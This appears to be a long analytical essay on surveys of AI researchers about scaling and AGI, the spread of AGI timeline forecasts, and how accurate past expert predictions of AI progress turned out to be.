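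A rough calculation shows how much this could change the result. Suppose that 171 of the 475 people in the sample (36%) answered the AGI questions, and 130 of them doubted scaling. If the other 304 had answered and split evenly, the share of doubters would fall from 76% to 59%. Doubters would be a minority of the sample only if fewer than about 35% of those 304 shared their view. So most of the sample probably doubted scaling, but the share may have been much smaller than three quarters. The calculation doesn't account for people who ignored the whole survey.

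The published percentages also contain at least one error. The hype chapter reports that 59% wanted a public repository of predictions about AI's capabilities, with regular checks on their accuracy, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%.

### What the question left open

The survey asked about existing AI systems, but the press often reported the result as doubt about large language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% doubted "the scaling up of large language models". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline, though its text correctly refers to existing AI systems. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) also described the result this way.

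Taken literally, "current AI approaches" covers much more than language models, including video generators, game-playing programs and systems that combine neural networks with explicit search. Anyone who doubts that scaling all of these would produce AGI must also doubt that scaling language models alone would, so the newspapers' version follows from an answer of "unlikely" to the literal question. But "dead end" doesn't follow, because someone who shares Hassabis's view of language models could also answer "unlikely".

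Respondents may not all have read "current AI approaches" literally. According to RTInsights, 84% said in another answer that neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. If everyone had taken the phrase to mean neural networks, those 84% should also have doubted that scaling them would work, but only 76% did. Perhaps some respondents counted systems that combine neural networks with other methods as current approaches, or slightly different groups answered the two questions.

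The word "current" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have counted reasoning models as a current approach and others as something new. Respondents had answered by March 7, 2025, when *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) announced the finished report. Reasoning models were then only months old, and AAAI's chapter on reasoning describes them as a subject of ongoing research.

Respondents also weren't asked for a probability or for the date when they expect AGI. Someone who gives scaling a 40% chance and someone who gives it a 1% chance could both call it unlikely, though their forecasts should be very different. Gizmodo dropped even this uncertainty, reporting that scaling "will not be sufficient". Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that Rossi told IBM, her employer, that people use the term "AGI" in different senses.

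### What the doubters want instead

AAAI's respondents seem to favour a different remedy from the researchers in the interviews. On the reasoning topic, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and about a quarter estimated at least 75%. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit rules and logical relations, such as "a daughter is a child", and derives conclusions from them. This topic would naturally attract researchers who work on symbolic methods, and 79% of those who answered called reasoning relevant to their own research.

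Sutton and LeCun both doubt that scaling is enough, but they also reject combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quotes Sutton calling the addition of a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "probably a mistake". LeCun has called such hybrids incompatible with the way neural networks learn. The majority who think scaling is insufficient therefore includes researchers who would fund opposing approaches.

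Supporters of symbolic methods have evidence that these methods can reduce the amount of training data needed. Jiayuan Mao, who did her doctorate at MIT, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber ball is behind the green cube. She told the journalist Nicola Jones that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, it still reaches 92%. This result addresses Sutskever's complaint that models need too much data, but only for a task whose objects and relations a programmer can list in advance.

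What counts as "symbolic" is also unclear. Scientific American includes systems in which a language model translates a problem into Python code, runs it and puts the result back into words. Software agents do this routinely. If that counts, today's products already contain a good deal of symbolic AI, and the 61.8% of respondents may be asking for less change than it seems.

Readers can also mistake the panel's opinions for the survey respondents'. The Decoder lists weaknesses that the report identifies in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and episodic memory (memory of particular events). The list nearly matches the one from the interviews, but it reflects the panel's views, not a vote of the 475 respondents. Rossi picked the panel herself, and the additional contributors to the AGI chapter included Yoshua Bengio. He also helped write the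 paper in which GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the AAAI report and that paper are not fully independent evidence.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked a similar question and had respondents guess the result. It polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified.

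One statement in the survey was that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, but had no neutral option. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. On average, respondents predicted that 47% of their colleagues would agree. This 30-point gap was the largest in the survey.

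The figure is low partly because the statement covers *any* important problem, so a respondent who expected scaling to fail on even one application had reason to disagree. In the same survey, 57% said that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. Since only 17% thought scaling would solve everything, at least about 40% of respondents must have thought both that large models were real progress and that scaling would leave something important unsolved.

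Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what researchers believed. Researchers learn what their colleagues think from lab mates, conference talks and social media, which give extra weight to prominent and controversial voices. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses about colleagues' views were wrong by an average of 20.9 points across the survey, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. Respondents overestimated support for scaling but underestimated how many colleagues thought that explicit linguistic structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary for some important applications. Half of them held that view.

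The misperception makes the doubts about scaling somewhat more credible as independent judgements. The average respondent thought the field was split almost evenly, so most doubters can't have been following what they saw as an overwhelming majority. They could still have learned the same arguments from the same teachers and papers. The case for independence is weaker for later surveys, because news stories since March 2025 have reported that three quarters of AI researchers doubt scaling, and some future respondents will have read them.

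The fall from 83% disagreeing in 2022 to 76% in 2025 doesn't show that confidence in scaling has grown. Michael and colleagues asked about every important language problem, whereas AAAI asked about AGI, and the two samples came from different communities. Results from NLP researchers can also vary a lot with who is sampled. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were 58% of the survey's respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main society. If their greater optimism about text-trained models extends to scaling, the share in favour of scaling would have been below 17% in a more representative sample.

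### A panel that asks for probabilities

LEAP's method avoids some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for numerical probabilities and dates, so it can distinguish a 40% chance from a 1% chance. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, who also give written reasons for their forecasts. The institute compares the panel's forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, who are chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments.

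Because LEAP can survey the same people again, its results can show whether opinions have changed or only the membership has. In summer 2025 and again in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AAAI's single survey can't show whether respondents who doubted scaling in early 2025 have since changed their minds.

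The eighth wave also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to the dispute over scaling, but the institute's highlights include no results for that question. Its headline forecasts don't show whether experts think scaling is enough either. For example, experts gave a combined 70% probability to AI reaching level 8 or higher by 2040. Someone could give that forecast because they expect scaling to succeed, because they expect a new method to arrive in time, or because they think AI can match electricity in importance without becoming AGI.

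LEAP's experts are also a broader group than the researchers in the other two surveys. An economist may be well placed to judge how quickly firms will adopt AI, but her opinion on whether larger models will learn continually is probably second-hand. Including such opinions makes the panel larger but adds little independent evidence about the technical question.

### The researchers who train the largest models

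Academics were 67% of respondents in AAAI's survey and 73% in the NLP survey, the two surveys that asked about scaling directly. About 90 of AAAI's respondents (19%) worked in corporate research. If they chose the AGI questions at the same rate as others chose the hype questions, only about 32 of them answered the AGI questions, and some of those presumably work at companies that don't train large models.

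The headline figure is therefore almost no evidence of opinion in industry. Only 19% of the survey's respondents worked in corporate research, and 24% of those who answered the AGI question didn't call scaling unlikely to be enough. If the AGI questions attracted the same mix of people as the whole survey, every corporate respondent could have rejected the majority view and the total could still have been 76%. The NLP survey is slightly better evidence. Industry researchers made up 22% of its respondents, but only 17% of all respondents agreed that scaling would be enough. Even if everyone who agreed worked in industry, roughly a quarter of the industry group must have disagreed.

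Academics and industry researchers are likely to differ on this question. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Academics also have less direct experience of the largest training runs, because companies have most of the hardware. Henry Kautz, who chaired the AAAI report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most of the scientific community, including AI researchers, underestimates the best systems, and that perception is a year or two behind the technology. If he is right, AAAI's respondents were partly judging models from 2023.

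However, researchers with industry experience often have a financial interest in scaling. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the AAAI panel, told Live Science that companies have invested too much to admit a mistake and can only "double down". Academics have an interest too, because people who can't afford a giant data centre are more useful to a field that needs new ideas. Since neither group is neutral, a survey that reported their views separately would be more informative than a larger one that combined them.

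The surveys indicate that most academic AI researchers who answer such questions, a group weighted towards North America, doubt that scaling existing methods is enough. The share is probably between three fifths and five sixths, depending on the question and on how many doubters chose to answer. Neither survey gives a separate figure for the few thousand people who build the leading models. The surveys also don't show that the doubters agree on what is missing or expect finding it to take long.

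## Why do experts who name the same gaps give different dates?

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI, and 52.4% of them said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. That means 54 researchers thought AGI needs a breakthrough and 68 thought it was already here or at most five years away. These groups add up to 122, so at least 19 of the 103 held both views. The sample is small, but it shows that people who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough can still expect it soon.

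Hassabis's forecasts also suggest that dates for AGI depend on something besides the list of missing abilities. His list has stayed much the same, yet during 2026 he moved his date several years earlier.

### From 2027 to 2098

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

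The AI Impacts surveys give much later dates. They ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 for the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 or 2060, depending on the source, in the 2022 survey. The wait until that date fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

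Most individuals fall between these groups. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human ones without AI | 2027 |
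| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does Nobel-level research in several fields | By early 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has every human cognitive ability, including the highest creativity | 2028 or 2029 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI, without gaps such as continual learning and computer use | About 2035 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2042 |
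| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

The LEAP dates make the experts' overall forecast look earlier than it is because they are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it does. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by the 50% conditional chance for 2050 gives an overall chance of 40% by that year. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between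 the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

### Different definitions

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they describe different events. An AI that runs a research laboratory better than any human team might still be unable to fix a leaking pipe. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and the surveyed researchers' date of 2042 could therefore both be right.

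But definitions can't explain the whole range of dates. LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost more than a person. AGI by that definition should therefore arrive first, yet LEAP's experts give it a later date. Hassabis uses one of the most demanding definitions in the table but gives one of the earliest dates.

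The groups also contain different people. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts invites authors from six leading AI venues. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at such venues. If people who build the largest models expect AGI sooner, this gap probably makes the survey's dates too late. A second gap probably has the same effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in the 2023 sample, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied only 84% as often as average, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

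### What the question says

Changing the question can move the date by more than half a century. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap between the two dates.

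According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests, while "every occupation" makes them think of a particular surgeon or nursery teacher. A job also involves noticing what needs doing and remembering last month's mistakes, which are close to the abilities Hassabis and Karpathy say AI lacks. Someone who considers those abilities when answering about occupations, but not about tasks, will give a later date for occupations.

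The gap shrank from 69 years in the 2023 survey to 56 in the 2024 survey, when the date for all occupations was 2098. That is still far more than the gap between Hassabis and Karpathy, so a headline that gives only the HLMI year leaves out one of the survey's main findings. The gap is only ten years for the earliest plausible dates, since respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

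Even the single year depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement. If five people's curves give HLMI a 90%, 90%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance by 2040, the mean is 43%, and the averaged curve will probably reach 50% soon after 2040. The median is only 20%, so using it instead may move the date decades later.

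### LEAP's three scenarios

A question in LEAP's first survey, from summer 2025, led to a dispute about its wording and what the answers measured. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, AI can make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as one from a major label, and robots in some modern homes can load a dishwasher.

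In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that this "slow" scenario already describes something close to AGI. The survey offered no scenario in which progress nearly stops, which could have anchored respondents to fast progress. Bouchard noted that even users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, predicted that household robots of this kind wouldn't arrive until mid-2032.

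Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents were choosing the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. His reply clarifies what "slow" meant but doesn't resolve the worry about anchoring. The Institute could test for anchoring by giving a comparable group a bottom scenario with even less progress and seeing whether their answers differ.

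Bouchard also objected that the Institute had treated a predicted vote share as a probability. The Institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that progress will be mixed could still answer 23% if she expects that share of the panel to call it rapid. Another expert could answer 23% because she sees a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that every panelist will call it that, and otherwise expects no votes for "rapid". Only the second expert's answer is also her probability of rapid progress.

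Murphy defended the method because it lets the Institute reward accurate answers even when no objective test can settle which scenario came true. In early December 2025, however, the Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to call the rapid scenario the closest match. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Bouchard credits a forum user called titotal with helping to persuade the Institute.

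The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because the Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The 80% answer is a real probability, although it still depends on how future panelists interpret the definition.

### How long a breakthrough takes

Experts who use the same definition and answer the same question can still disagree about how fast research moves. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree that AGI needs exactly two breakthroughs. The first is continual learning, and the second is a kind of long-term planning that builds on it, so researchers can't start on the second until they have the first. The optimist thinks each will take three years on average, and the pessimist thinks ten.

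A simple model gives each breakthrough an exponential waiting time, meaning that the chance of success next month is the same however long researchers have already been trying. If *m* is the mean wait for one breakthrough, the chance of having both after *t* years is

1 − e^(−t/m) × (1 + t/m).

This reaches one half when *t* is about 1.68 times *m*. The optimist's median is therefore about 5 years and the pessimist's about 17, or roughly 2032 and 2044 counting from the end of 2026. The optimist gives AGI a 50% chance within five years, and the pessimist gives it 9%, yet both would give the same answer if an interviewer asked only what was missing.

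If researchers can pursue both breakthroughs at once, the chance of having them after *t* years is (1 − e^(−t/m))², and the medians fall to about 3.7 years for the optimist and 12.3 for the pessimist. If AGI needs only one breakthrough, they fall to about 2.1 and 6.9. When research is sequential, the choice between "one" and "two" in Hassabis's phrase "one or two more big breakthroughs" therefore changes the pessimist's median by about ten years and the optimist's by about three.

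There is little evidence for choosing between three years and ten. The transformer dates from 2017, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. Someone who counts both as breakthroughs might infer that one arrives about every seven years. Counting smaller advances as well gives a shorter wait, but an advance of that size might not be enough to solve continual learning.

The model is also too simple. Researchers learn from failed attempts, so the chance of success should probably rise over time, and AI research now has far more money and people than it had in 2017. But the model leaves out the time needed to turn a discovery into a reliable product. It also assumes that both experts know how many breakthroughs they need, when even Schulman says it is hard to know what is missing.

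### Whether AI will speed up the search

The pessimist's estimate of ten years may be reasonable if human researchers keep working at their past speed. But the same breakthroughs will arrive sooner if AI makes research faster, so whether it will is one of the most important disagreements behind the different dates.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores on an index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It roughly guessed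 that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. If that speedup applied to both of the pessimist's breakthroughs and stayed constant, her median would fall from 17 years to about 10. If the speedup grew as AI improved, her median would fall further.

It is much less clear whether the figure applies to breakthroughs. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that the index covers tasks with easily checked results and could exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's researchers also use the models mainly as assistants. An assistant that writes an experiment's code in ten minutes saves a researcher most of a day, but it doesn't necessarily help her think of the right experiment. And a laboratory with thousands of new ideas still needs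 computing power to test them. Alexander considers this one of the biggest gaps in his own forecast, because nobody knows what happens to progress when AI talent far exceeds the available computing power.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The technology writer Ramez Naam offers a competing explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending also pays for data and staff, so the economists' finding could be partly right even if METR is right about training compute.

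The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much this assumption matters. In December 2025 the group moved its date for full automation of coding three to five years later, in significant part because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). Eleven months later it moved its forecasts earlier, and METR's report was the biggest single reason. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%.

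Other well-informed people were surprised too. Zvi, who wasn't, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists disagree this much about how fast research is moving now, they will probably disagree more about its speed in 2030.

### How test results translate into real work

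Forecasters often start from the same graph and reach different dates. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80% success, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. To turn this into a date for automating programmers, a forecaster must decide how long the horizon needs to be and how quickly it will grow.

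In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project changed both assumptions. He had thought that automating coding would require an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because of a new Claude model's performance. He also reduced his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists these changes among the reasons his median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

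In a simplified calculation, such assumptions change the date by about two years, even with the same starting measurement. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from a 3.1-hour horizon to one working year takes a little over nine doublings, or about three years at four months each. Reaching three working years takes nearly eleven doublings, or five years at 5.5 months each. The calculation assumes steady growth, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people strongly disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. They add that perhaps no finite horizon on these tests corresponds to replacing programmers.

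Naam's main objection is that the tests are too tidy. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own research work, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Forecasts based on test scores imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months. His claim that horizons are also growing much more slowly in real work matters more, because getting from 16 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. That would take a little over four years at one doubling every four months, but 13 years at one a year.

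Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, also disagree about how much benchmark scores indicate about progress towards HLMI, so a higher score won't settle their dispute over when it will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that people can expect similar progress on benchmarks yet give very different dates for HLMI. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, whereas Erdil has argued that it will take several decades.

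### Disagreement and doubt

Forecasts vary partly because each expert is unsure of her own answer and partly because experts disagree with one another, sometimes by a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

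Uncertainty within the individual forecasts accounts for 69% of the total variance when the optimist's and pessimist's forecasts are combined, even though the pessimist thinks breakthroughs take more than three times as long as the optimist does. Variance measures how widely the possible dates spread around the mean. The optimist's forecast has a mean of 6 years and a variance of 18, while the pessimist's has a mean of 20 years and a variance of 200. The two variances average 109, and the disagreement between the means adds 49, for a total of 158.

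A single date doesn't show this uncertainty. The pessimist's median is 17 years away, but she still gives AGI a 25% chance within ten years. Hassabis's estimate of two to three years and Karpathy's of a decade may conflict less than they seem to, since each might give the other's date a fair chance. Alexander does give a range, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. That range starts at the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher and ends after the 2042 estimate for HLMI.

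## How accurate have experts' forecasts of AI progress been?

AI researchers and skilled forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests, and they have often expected progress in robotics and video games too soon. This record covers only shorter-term predictions whose dates have passed, on subjects from poker to mathematics exams, because nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2042.

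### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance that AI will beat the best poker players by a certain date and a 30% chance that robots will fold laundry well by then. If AI succeeds at poker but the robots fail, her score is the average of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, which is 0.065. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages 0.33.

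A Brier score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. If one in 20 events on a list happens, a forecaster who gives every event a 5% chance scores just under 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual events. Experts' scores are more informative when compared with those of a simple rule, such as giving every event the same probability or extending the past trend.

### The 2016 survey

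In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers about when 32 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reported the results, gave reasons to doubt the accuracy of such forecasts. A long study of political forecasts had found experts less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI may be even harder to predict because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. But the paper also noted that long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been very regular. The experts expected AI to do many of the tasks within ten years, so the survey would in time provide evidence of their reliability.

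Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts for 32 tasks in February 2023. For each task, respondents had given the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year of trying. He took the median answers and counted a task as done only if a developer had shown it publicly. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine tasks to be done by then, and he judged that ten had been, though he thought the true number could be from seven to 15.

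The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that it would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything one and a half times sooner. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score was 0.31. He concluded that the experts were fairly accurate about the overall pace and had some idea which areas would move fastest.

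The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. Levermore rounded most forecasts down, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10%. After rounding, the experts gave 24 tasks a 10% chance, seven a 50% chance and one a 90% chance. AI had done six of the 24, three of the seven, and the one rated at 90%. A forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance, expecting nine successes but not knowing which, would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The 0.31 also came from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Levermore acknowledges that the rounding is unfair to the experts, so a finer calculation might show more skill.

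Alexander graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was even more impressed. He compared the median forecast date for each task with the year AI first managed it, and found that six forecasts were too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside the range between the experts' 10% and 90% dates. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by the time he graded the survey, and it hadn't.

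### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and the same rule for choosing researchers. Only 45 of the 740 respondents had taken part in the first survey. The table gives the median dates from both surveys for some of the tasks, with Alexander's judgement of when AI first did each one.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
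| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
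| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the 32 tasks, all earlier than the 2022 median. Eight of the nine came before the date by which the experts gave them a 10% chance. Alexander describes these eight as falling outside a 90% confidence interval, but the range from the 10% date to the 90% date is an 80% interval.

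The absence of late results is uninformative because Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023, and its earliest median date was 2024. The number of surprises is more informative, because experts who gave each of those eight results less than a 10% chance should have expected far fewer of them to happen. The real number may be higher, since Alexander's grading of the 2016 survey lists two more tasks as done by 2022 (transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video) that his grading of the 2022 survey leaves out.

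The experts gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. They predicted 2027 for poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. AI Impacts kept the poker question only to match the first survey. The experts also predicted 2025 for writing simple Python programs and for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, both of which AI had done in 2021.

Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would survey them about something AI had already done, and so took the question to mean something harder. To test this, Alexander looked at five tasks that AI had not done when the survey closed but that ChatGPT managed about three months later. The experts had expected them to take five, four, five, ten and nine years, so the errors were not limited to questions about things AI had already done. But this comparison can't rule out a difference in standards. A researcher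 who thinks a "good" answer has to satisfy a specialist might deny that ChatGPT passed, and might have said the same about earlier systems.

The experts were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they predicted and the actual order. This suggests that expert opinion is a weak guide to which abilities are hard for AI.

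### A fixed number of years away

Alexander suggests that many respondents gave a number of years to convey how hard a problem seemed, rather than to predict a calendar date. A researcher who thinks a problem is hard but not impossible, and wants to sound supportive of the people working on it, might say in 2016 that it is six years away and say the same in 2022. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, her first answer is off by one year and her second by five, although she produced both in the same way.

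Between the two surveys, experts' forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years later if experts always predicted the same number of years ahead, and not at all if experts were forecasting calendar years and had learned nothing new.

The forecasts for individual tasks support part of his explanation. In 2016 the median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them, so experts do seem to favor round numbers. But the most common forecast fell from ten years to five, which wouldn't have happened if experts always predicted the same number of years ahead. Eight of the 15 tasks forecast for 2026 in the first survey moved only to 2027. Two of the mathematics tasks moved decades earlier, so respondents were paying some attention to progress.

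A later date can also be a sensible response to failure. Experts forecast that robots would fold laundry in 5.5 years in the first survey and in five years in the second. Robots still couldn't do it after the six years between the surveys, so moving the date was reasonable. The hypothesis is more convincing for essay writing, where the date slipped by two years even though language models had improved a great deal. It doesn't fit the HLMI forecasts, whose median date barely moved between 2016 and 2022 and then came much closer.

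### The same tasks in 2026

Of the 32 median dates experts gave in 2016, 28 fall by the end of 2026. Nine tasks provide a clear test because the experts gave each a 90% chance of being achieved by 2026. Alexander counted four of the nine as done by 2023. The other five were playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry, and doing telephone banking as well as a person. Well-calibrated experts would be wrong about roughly one of nine such forecasts, so the 2016 respondents were overconfident about these tasks unless AI has since mastered at least four of the remaining five.

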